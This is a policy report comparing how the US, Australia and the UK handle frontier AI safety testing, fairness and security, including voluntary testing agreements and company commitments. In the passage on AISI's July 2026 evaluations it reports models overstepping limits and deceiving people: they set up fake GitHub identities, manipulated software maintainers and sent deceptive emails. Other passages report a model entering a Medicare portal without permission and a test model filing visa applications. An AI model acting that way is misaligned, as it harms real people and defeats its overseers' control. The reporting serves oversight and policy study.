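# Whether voluntary and sector-specific rules can cover frontier AI safety testing, fairness and security

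## What do national AI plans require, and what do they leave out?

A national AI plan sets out how a government wants artificial intelligence to develop in its country. Most of the text usually covers data centres, skills, research funding and the use of AI in ministries, and a smaller part covers risk. The United States published such a plan in July 2025 and Australia in December 2025. The United Kingdom has worked since March 2023 from a white paper, a formal policy statement without the force of law. None of these three documents requires a company to test its most powerful models before release, to show that an AI system's decisions are fair, or to meet a security standard. The three governments rely on agreements with the companies and on existing laws.

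Most of the argument is about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks and companies build it into many products, so the same model may draft a letter, write software and answer a nurse's question about a dose. The developer is the company that builds the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model on people or puts it into a product, such as a bank that sorts loan applications with it or a firm that sells hospitals a note-taking tool. Some companies both develop and deploy models.

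Pre-deployment testing means testing a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before anyone releases it or puts it to use. A tester might check whether the model can help a beginner make a pathogen, or whether it can break into a computer network on its own. Banks and hospital suppliers can hardly do this in the developer's place, because they normally get the model only after release.

Governments can address AI safety testing, fairness and security with three instruments. A voluntary framework is a set of commitments or procedures that a company may join or leave without legal penalty. For example, a coffee roaster accepts fair-trade inspections for as long as it wants to use the label. A sector-specific rule comes from a law or regulator that covers one field of activity, whatever technology people use in it. A taxi driver, for instance, needs a licence whether the car runs on petrol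 or batteries. A horizontal law applies to AI across all sectors, much as data-protection law puts the same duties on a dentist, a supermarket and a tax office. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known example.

### The United States: instructions to agencies

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) places almost no duties on AI developers. Its introduction, signed by three of President Trump's advisers, calls the contents "policy recommendations". The law firm Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) counts more than 100 directives to a wide range of federal agencies. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), from AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, classifies the plan as applying primarily to the government and not to the private sector.

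The White House's central recommendation on evaluation was that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate frontier systems for national security risks, mainly cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. CAISI is an office in the Commerce Department that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. According to the text in AGORA, it is to carry out these evaluations "in partnership with frontier AI developers". The recommendation does not specify what happens if a developer declines. The president addressed frontier model testing again in a June 2026 order.

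The other recommendations on evaluation aim to improve testing through guidelines for agencies that want to evaluate the AI they use, money for testbeds, and meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers compare methods. The White House also suggested that regulators should, "over time", explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. On open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, it said plainly that whether and how to release a model, open or closed, is "fundamentally up to the developer".

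In this plan, the White House used "bias" to mean political slant. In writing on AI and fairness, the word usually means treating some group of people worse, as when a hiring tool turns down more women than equally qualified men. The White House recommended that federal agencies buy large language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots) only from companies that keep their models objective and free of "top-down ideological bias". It also recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation.

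This is also the only recommendation about model behaviour that became binding at once. On the same day, the president signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which, according to Akin's summary, requires all federal agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality first. The order affects developers only if they want federal contracts, and it does not apply to private employers or lenders whose systems disadvantage a protected group.

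The White House plan offered companies help with security but set no security standard for them. It proposed that defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies work with leading developers to protect their technology from hackers and insiders. It also proposed a centre where operators of critical infrastructure could share information about AI threats, and guidance for private firms on weaknesses specific to AI. The plan's new technical standards are for high-security data centres that will serve the military and intelligence services.

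The White House did propose mandatory rules in one related field, the supply of synthetic DNA. Laboratories can order synthetic DNA by post, and a malicious customer could order pieces of a pathogen. The White House recommended requiring every institution with federal research funding to use only suppliers that screen their orders and customers. It also recommended that the government create enforcement mechanisms "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". So the administration recognised the weakness of unchecked promises in DNA screening, but left the testing of AI models to partnership.

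Two further recommendations affect how far other laws can fill the gap. The White House called for a review of all investigations begun under the previous administration by the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer-protection agency, to ensure they do not "unduly burden AI innovation". It also wanted agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, and to limit that funding where the rules might make it less effective. Relying on existing law to address consumer harm requires somebody to enforce it, and these recommendations push enforcers towards restraint.

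### Australia: ten guardrails, dropped and partly revived

Australia came much closer to a general duty. On 5 September 2024 the government published two texts. One was a Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which the law firm Baker McKenzie's briefing *Australia* described as ten "guardrails" on matters such as testing, transparency and accountability. The other, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. Developers and deployers would have had to test their systems, monitor them once in use, keep records, and give people a way to challenge a decision. The proposal counted highly capable general-purpose models as high-risk in their own right, so the duty to test would have applied to frontier developers as well as the firms that use their models.

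The Australian Government's reason was that its consultations had shown the current regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. The public had a month to respond. *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) reports that the government had put 275 submissions online by mid-October.

In August 2025 Australia's Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended against mandatory guardrails in an interim report. The law firm White & Case reports in its *Australian AI Update* that the commission preferred existing technology-neutral laws, to avoid discouraging innovation. In October new guidance with six "essential practices" effectively replaced the ten in the voluntary standard, according to MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*. On 2 December 2025 ministers released the Department of Industry, Science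 and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025). The law firm Piper Alderman wrote that the government had "officially abandoned" the mandatory guardrails with this plan.

Established laws were to "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, and each regulator would remain responsible for harms in its own field. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources argued that this approach is flexible, draws on regulators' existing expertise, and lets the government target particular harms as they appear. Its case was also economic, since companies had announced plans for Australian data centres that could exceed A$100 billion and the department wanted to give business certainty. *Australia's AI Future* (2025), a news report, linked the absence of strict new laws to a warning that regulation could cost the economy billions.

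The new element in the plan was an AI Safety Institute, for which ministers set aside A$29.9 million, as MLex's *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms* (2025) reported. The institute covers both "upstream" risks, which arise from a model's capabilities and how its developer built and trained it, and "downstream" harms, which people experience when someone uses a system. It is to monitor, test and share information, publish research, and advise regulators. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed no power for the institute to demand access to a model or delay a release.

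The plan makes existing law its foundation, although fifteen months earlier the government had judged that law unfit for the distinct risks of AI. Much of the work to repair the law was still unfinished, which weakens the case for the change. The plan lists reforms against algorithmic bias as under consideration, a review of health regulation as in progress, and a modernised Privacy Act as in development. White & Case later described the whole approach as "light on regulatory and legislative reform". In the government's favour, a Treasury review had found that consumers have the same protections for AI products as for any others, and the department promised targeted laws where a need became clear. That promise carries less weight because, under the plan's disclaimer, the publication does not commit the Commonwealth to any particular course of action.

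The policy lasted less than a year. In July 2026, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced mandatory "Australian Standards for AI" in *AI in Australia's interests* and said they expected them to become law early in 2027. The standards deal mostly with the power, water and siting of large data centres. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the AI safety priorities the government listed that month included a "digital duty of care", which would require AI companies to build in safety from the design stage.

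The larger turn came on 10 November, after an OpenAI model had got into a Medicare data portal without permission. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced compulsory safety and security standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, and a regulator with power to impose significant penalties, as Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) lists the duties:

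- keep security controls throughout development and deployment;
- take responsibility for managing serious model risks;
- permit independent evaluations;
- report incidents quickly;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- keep up with the standards as the technology changes.

On the day of the announcement, the government gave no date for a bill and did not say how large the penalties would be. The list does not specify whether evaluation must happen before release. It also contains nothing on discrimination, which the 2024 guardrails would have partly addressed through a right to challenge decisions. The new proposal covers fewer companies than the guardrails ministers dropped, and it covers safety testing and security but not fairness.

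### The United Kingdom and other countries

British policy has been steadier. In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, with five principles for regulators to apply in their own fields: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning that a person can dispute a decision and have it corrected. The law firm Mishcon de Reya said in *Government white paper proposes five principles for AI development and use* (2023) that the plan involved no new legislation and no new regulator. The principles had no statutory basis at first, and existing regulators were to apply them through guidance. Ministers argued that "rushed attempts to regulate AI too early would risk stifling innovation".

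A year later the UK Government reported that the approach had let regulators make "bespoke measures" for different parts of the economy. This is an advantage in sectors that have a regulator, because the medicines regulator knows what a safe diagnostic tool looks like and the financial regulator knows how lenders behave. But no existing British regulator specialised in frontier models. For those the government relies on the AI Security Institute (AISI), which is not a regulator and tests models by agreement with developers.

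At the end of 2025, several other governments also relied largely on voluntary measures. Japan's parliament passed an AI promotion law in May 2025 under which companies are to cooperate with government policy but face no fines. India issued governance guidelines in November to encourage responsible adoption (Hill, 2025). Canada came close to passing a horizontal law, but its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, leaving a voluntary 2023 code for generative AI.

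The table sets out what the main plans themselves add for companies. It leaves aside other law that may apply.

| Plan | Safety testing | Fairness of decisions | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, July 2025 | Voluntary: CAISI tests in partnership with developers | None; a separate order binds federal buyers on "ideological bias" | Voluntary: guidance and shared threat information |
| Australia, December 2025 | Voluntary: company guidance, and an institute without power to demand access | Voluntary guidance; reform on algorithmic bias under consideration | Voluntary for companies; policy requirements for government bodies that use AI |
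| Australia, proposal of November 2026 | Binding if enacted, for frontier companies | None | Binding if enacted, for frontier companies |
| United Kingdom, since March 2023 | Voluntary: a principle for regulators, and AISI tests by agreement | Voluntary: a principle for regulators | Voluntary: a principle for regulators |

### When a missing clause becomes a gap

Existing law may still cover areas marked "none" or "voluntary" in the table, because a national plan is a statement of policy and other laws apply whether or not it mentions them. An Australian bank that uses AI to refuse loans must still comply with consumer and discrimination law, and the country's prudential and securities regulators give guidance on AI in finance. Andrew Charlton, the Australian assistant minister for technology, makes a useful distinction between ordinary harms, such as an unsafe medical device or a welfare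 decision that nobody can explain, and a "second horizon" that includes frontier AI. Existing regulators have many tools for dealing with the ordinary harms, but it is much less clear what tools they have for frontier AI.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake, because a statute that a government cites may mention the right subject and still do nothing to prevent the harm. Four tests help to tell the cases apart.

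The first criterion is coverage, meaning whether any rule exists for the risk. Reach is whether the rule binds the party able to prevent the harm. That party is usually the developer for a dangerous capability, and often the deployer for an unfair loan refusal. Timing is whether the rule applies before the harm or only gives the victim a claim afterwards. A later claim may be tolerable for a faulty phone contract, where a refund makes up for most of the harm, but it is inadequate for a released pathogen. Force is whether anyone can enforce the rule with a fine, a ban, a court order or the loss of a contract.

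Suppose an Australian company sells hospitals a diagnostic program that contains a frontier model. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medical devices, oversees AI in medical device software, so its rules cover the risk. They apply before sale, and the regulator can enforce them. The weak point is that the regulator deals with the company that supplies the device, which may be unable to find or fix a fault in the underlying model.

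Device regulators don't check the same model's ability to break into computer networks, because that ability has nothing to do with diagnosis. A government institute may test for it before release, which is the ideal time, if the developer agrees. But under the December 2025 plan, a developer could refuse the test, or release the model despite a bad result, without breaching any duty the plan created.

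## How does voluntary testing before release work?

Five leading developers have agreed to let the US government test their models before release, although no federal law requires it. Anthropic and OpenAI have given the government access since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). AISI's tests in Britain also depend on developers' consent.

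CAISI has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), still lists some of its work under the old initials.

### From the agreement to the result

An agreement sets what testers may look for and where they may work. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes an office that makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations. The office concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The May agreements also allow government evaluators to test in classified environments, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). NIST's list does not name loss of control, in which a model acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop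 it, though the words "such as" indicate that the list is not exhaustive.

The testers then need access, often more than a customer gets. In its July 2026 cybersecurity evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI connected both models to the internet and turned off key cyber-safety classifiers, which are filters meant to catch dangerous requests or answers (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Turning the filters off lets testers learn what a model could do for somebody who had found a way around them, while testing with the filters on mainly shows how well the filters work.

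Both models went beyond what the testers had planned, taking 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations (17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol). They set up fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They also manipulated people who maintain real software projects and sent deceptive emails. AISI traced all 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, so they were not separate incidents. Nolan does not give the number of test runs, so the counts cannot be used to compare the models' failure rates.

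AISI set out to measure hacking skill, but it also learned something about loss of control when the models turned from the test environment to real targets. Its researchers still do not fully understand why this happened. The finding supports expert testing with deep access, because a checklist of known dangers would probably have missed the behaviour. But the institute's own precautions also failed, and it is now building network controls and live monitoring to catch such behaviour sooner. Both models had already reached some customers by July, so the finding came too late to affect their first release.

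Whether the results are published depends on the government. AISI published its findings about the 19 actions. In the United States, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the president's June order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. However, NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. CAISI didn't need permission to test it because anyone can download the weights, but it finished the assessment after the model's release.

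PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. If a political office hears the test results first and the public never hears them, outsiders have little chance of noticing that somebody has played down a bad one.

If the testers find a serious danger and the developer disagrees, the developer can add safeguards and invite the testers back, or release the model anyway. AISI has no power to delay a release, and CAISI's voluntary agreements don't give it that power either. The government can try to persuade the developer or look for another law to use.

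### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump made pre-release testing more formal with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting top AI executives to the signing. *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, attributes the postponement to concern that the draft could hurt American competitiveness. The signed order allows the government up to 30 days with a model. The May draft would have allowed 90, according to Your AI Reference (2026), a small website.

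The process in the order starts with a classified benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that the government can use to score any model's "advanced cyber capabilities". Agencies also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects military networks, consults other officials and then decides which models meet that threshold. A developer may ask for a ruling while a model is still in development.

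If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The aim is for organisations that run critical infrastructure to use the model early to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have the same tool. Elsewhere in the order, Trump named rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should get similar help.

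The thirty days are a maximum, so a developer could offer three and still meet the terms. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before public release. The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could help somebody make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model. CAISI could still test it for biological risk under its own agreements.

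Trump's order also rules out licensing, as nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, permit or "preclearance" for developing or releasing a model. Under a separate clause, the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. An agency therefore cannot use the order to punish a developer for not taking part, and a developer cannot sue under it to challenge the NSA's ruling.

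Companies may have commercial reasons to take part in voluntary testing. Morrison Foerster told its clients that early engagement might let them influence the choice of trusted partners and build credibility with national security agencies. These benefits are much more valuable to a company that hopes to sell to the government than to one that doesn't.

The order also made CAISI less central. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency design the process, while the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is one of several bodies they consult. The NSA has expertise in breaking into computers, but Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of a bill on frontier AI, has argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan reported.

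### The framework nobody outside has read

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they roughly met that deadline. An official confirmed on 3 August that it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and staff went through it with invited companies at the White House the next day. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft. The White House did not publish the text, and almost everything known about it comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

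The framework covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" had a clear definition. Ramkumar (2026) adds in the Wall Street Journal that the relevant capabilities are cybersecurity and hacking. By that measure, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to deal with the government, while Meta and SpaceX might not. A month later, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) quoted a source who summed up the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

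During the review, the model sits in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have only limited access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict internal deployment (a company's use of its own model before, or without, public release), which many earlier proposals ignored. But the restriction would come late, because officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, and by then employees may have been working with the model for months. Late submission lets the government test nearly the same product that customers will get, but it leaves less time to fix whatever the testers find.

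The framework does not cover open-weight models, and according to Axios, its text specifies that nothing in it should restrict them after release. The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds. A developer can switch off a closed model, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so testing before release matters more for open models. The exemption pleases some companies, but Nolan reports that some people in the industry fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

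The Chinese developers of the strongest open models were never likely to volunteer for testing. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), referring to models from Moonshot and Alibaba. That is a fair defence of the framework as a tool for cooperation, but it doesn't justify exempting the American companies that release open models, which the government could have invited like the others.

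The White House has given no reason for keeping the text private and did not answer when Semafor asked (*White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026). There is a good case for classifying the benchmarks, because a developer could train a model to score just below a published threshold, and attackers might learn something from the test questions. But the framework itself is not classified, as Constantin pointed out, and it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing which office reviews a model or how a company can object. Secrecy also makes a voluntary scheme less effective. Semafor reported that some people in the industry feared that firms left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about. Even the firms at the briefing had to rely on memory, because officials did not let them scan or photograph the final version.

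The framework's text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers. Its legal status had not changed either. A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, first met officially on 15 October and began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s AI task force starts work* (2026).

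### Can a developer say no?

On paper, any developer can decline. Two events in June 2026, while agencies were still writing the framework, gave companies reason to doubt it.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models from every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". It used export controls, the laws that restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic disclosed the directive, which cited national security, and a US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for all customers, including Americans. Ramkumar's report indicates that the ban on Fable was over by early August.

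Two weeks later, the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI confirmed the request in its announcement and agreed to it, but wrote that such government control over early access should not become normal practice, because it keeps the best tools from users and from the people who defend computer networks. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, so the restriction lasted less than two weeks.

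Accounts differ on how much control the government had over which partners got access. Axios wrote of "government-approved partners", while OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Waiting for official approval is much closer to needing a licence than informing officials as a courtesy.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps add up to a licensing regime that is "voluntary" in name only. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, also told Semafor that the framework is a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites CSET analyst Jessica Ji, who described a system of soft compliance in which a company has no room to refuse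 once the White House decides that its model is a security risk. Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if somebody raised safety concerns afterwards.

However, nobody has shown that Anthropic was punished for refusing a test. The Commerce Department could have acted without the order, because it used export-control law that long predates it. The Center for American Progress itself concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. OpenAI gave a commercial reason for cooperating, saying it thought a limited preview was the best path to a wider release.

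Still, the critics have the stronger argument about the leading companies, since the programme is close to compulsory for about three of them. OpenAI received its request two weeks after a competitor lost its best products overnight, and treating the request as optional would have been reckless. The framework is optional for companies that are further from the frontier or release open weights, and it has almost no effect on them.

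This informal pressure lacks the features that make a real licence tolerable. A licensing law would normally state what an applicant has to show, how long the decision may take and where to appeal. Anthropic and OpenAI had no published standard to meet in June. The James Madison Institute had argued in May that the administration "does not need coercive authority to accomplish its goals", because CAISI was already testing models by consent. The administration used coercive authority a month later, which suggests it did not think consent was enough.

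### Britain's access and Washington's permission

AISI's position is weaker still, because most of the models it wants to test belong to foreign companies. In 2026 the Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed this decision, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Trump's representatives did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the account rests on the Telegraph's reporting alone.

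In August, Axios asked whether foreign governments could count as trusted partners under the new framework, but nobody would answer, and the British government did not respond to several requests for comment. In mid-October, Conner still considered it an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

The episode is a better test of goodwill than a company's refusal would have been because, as far as anyone has reported, the developers had not fallen out with AISI, and AISI had done nothing to lose their trust. Washington asked them to stop, and Britain had no legal claim with which to oppose the request. The request also covered the period before release, when a finding can still change a launch. Britain has its access back, but Washington could make the same request again at any time.

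A statutory right of access would help only partly. Parliament could require any company that sells a model in Britain to submit it for testing, but Britain might then require an American company to share a model that the US government had asked it not to share. The company would at least have to weigh a legal obligation against a request, whereas at present its arrangement with Britain is informal and the US government can shut down its products. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the export-control directive as a direct exercise of the control the United States can exert over any AI company.

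### How the programmes do on the four tests

The programmes cover hacking well and biological and chemical weapons reasonably well, but their coverage of loss of control is uncertain. NIST does not list loss of control among CAISI's main risks, and AISI came across it in July while testing for something else. This may improve, because the Super Intelligence Force has commissioned a report that will include "model control and accountability". The programmes do not cover fairness, so a model could pass every test and still rank job applicants by race. The framework sets strict security conditions for storing a model during the government's review, but no known rule in it requires the same protection for the weights in the months before or after.

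One advantage of voluntary testing over most sector-specific rules is that the testers deal directly with the developer, which can retrain the model or delay its release. But voluntary testing covers only developers who agree to it, and the companies outside the August framework include some whose models nobody could withdraw after release.

The programmes' main strength is timing, because they can act before release and governments set them up quickly. The US agencies went from a signed order to a finished framework in about two months, while Australia announced its compulsory standards without a date for a bill. An agreement is also easier to revise than a statute when models change every few months. But testers can miss the early period of internal use, and sometimes the launch as well, as the late submission of models and AISI's July evaluations show.

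The tests have also been good. The NSA knows which attacks work against real networks, and it could not publish that knowledge in a rulebook. Companies have handed over unfinished products, and AISI has tested models without their usual filters. Lawyers would probably advise a company to share less with an agency that could fine it, and governments often cite this as a reason to keep the system voluntary. The events of June have weakened that argument. Developers already have a motive to report less if an honest report of a dangerous capability can lead to a sudden ban with no published standard and no clear way to appeal.

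The programmes fail on enforcement, because a developer can refuse a test, ignore a finding or release a model early without breaking the rules of either. The US government can stop a release under export-control law, as it did with Anthropic, but officials decide case by case when to use that power. Britain has not shown that it has an equivalent power.

The administration has begun to use firmer language. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force declared that AI companies must report and fix security incidents, after Anthropic disclosed that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website. The task force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but named no penalty for companies that fail to report, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

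## Do AI companies keep their voluntary commitments?

The reporting duty the White House announced in October 2026 is one of many AI promises without penalties. Companies have been making such promises to governments since 2023. Researchers compared some of these promises with what the companies later published and found that, on average, the companies could document about half of what they had promised the White House. Since 2025, several companies have also loosened their promises to stop work if a model became too dangerous.

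### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm, as an attacker would. They also promised to share information about dangers, guard the weights of unreleased models, reward outsiders who report weaknesses, and publish what their models can and cannot do. The red-teaming commitment covered risks including biological weapons, hacking, bias and discrimination, so the commitments dealt with safety, security and fairness together.

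The commitments were loosely worded. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. A company could release a model weaker than GPT-4 without having to meet any of its terms. The September text compared each new model with the same company's previous best, so it also covered companies behind the frontier. Neither version specified how much testing would be enough.

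Sixteen companies, including Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu of China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a policy stating which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below limits the company had set.

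*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes frameworks in which developers commit in advance to particular safety measures once a model crosses a threshold. For example, a company might decide that a model able to guide a beginner through making a pathogen needs stronger filters and better-protected weights before release. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, ten of them among the original sixteen in Seoul. California and New York have since passed laws that require large developers to publish a framework.

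Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, similarly pledged in December 2024 to assess the safety of their models before release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and for the ability to copy themselves, but Zhang and colleagues note that it did not publish the results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it kept its pledge.

### How the companies scored

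Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories of the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insiders who might steal model weights. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed in 76% of cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

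The average score was 53%. The table shows the results for eight of the companies, with separate columns for red-teaming and the security of model weights.

| Company | All indicators | Red-teaming | Weight security |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 100% | 67% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 100% | 67% |
| Google | 77% | 67% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 33% | 67% |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | 67% | 67% | 0% |
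| Nvidia | 50% | 67% | 0% |
| Apple | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 16 | 53% | 35% | 17% or 23% |

Red-teaming was the first promise on the list, yet only seven companies documented internal red-teaming and eight documented external red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for testing every risk named in the commitments. Those risks included bias and discrimination, so a company could lose the point by not testing for fairness. Only seven companies earned the point for reporting publicly on risks to society.

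Model weight security had the lowest average score of the eight commitments. Wang and colleagues report it as both 17% and 23%, because they score Palantir at zero in their text and at 100% in a table. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

A score of zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, so it doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. This limitation matters most for weight security, since a company that describes its defences in detail may help a thief. Some signatories also develop few models and have little to protect. But at least one company met each indicator on weight security, which suggests the others could have disclosed more without helping thieves much.

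The scoring method can also overstate how well companies keep their commitments. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Without that commitment, the average score drops to about 47%. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A superficial model test could earn the same point as a thorough one, because the researchers recorded only whether a company tested its models.

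A high score also doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some of what these companies promised the White House was what they were already doing.

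The newest independent index rates companies less favourably. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, asked seven outside reviewers to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. In the overall results from July, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The companies did worst on existential safety, meaning their plans for keeping control of a system that could threaten humanity. The previous edition, in December 2025, covered eight companies and also gave few grades above a C, according to Kulp's *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (2025).

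These grades depend more on judgement than the White House scores do. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI, and several reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers relied mostly on public material and a survey that four of the nine companies did not answer. Mistral objected that the approach penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls. That objection is reasonable for customers such as banks and hospitals, but someone who downloads a model to attack a network will not add safety controls.

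### Weaker promises and delayed models

The index reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause development near a danger threshold. They called this "moving the goalposts".

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met those conditions.

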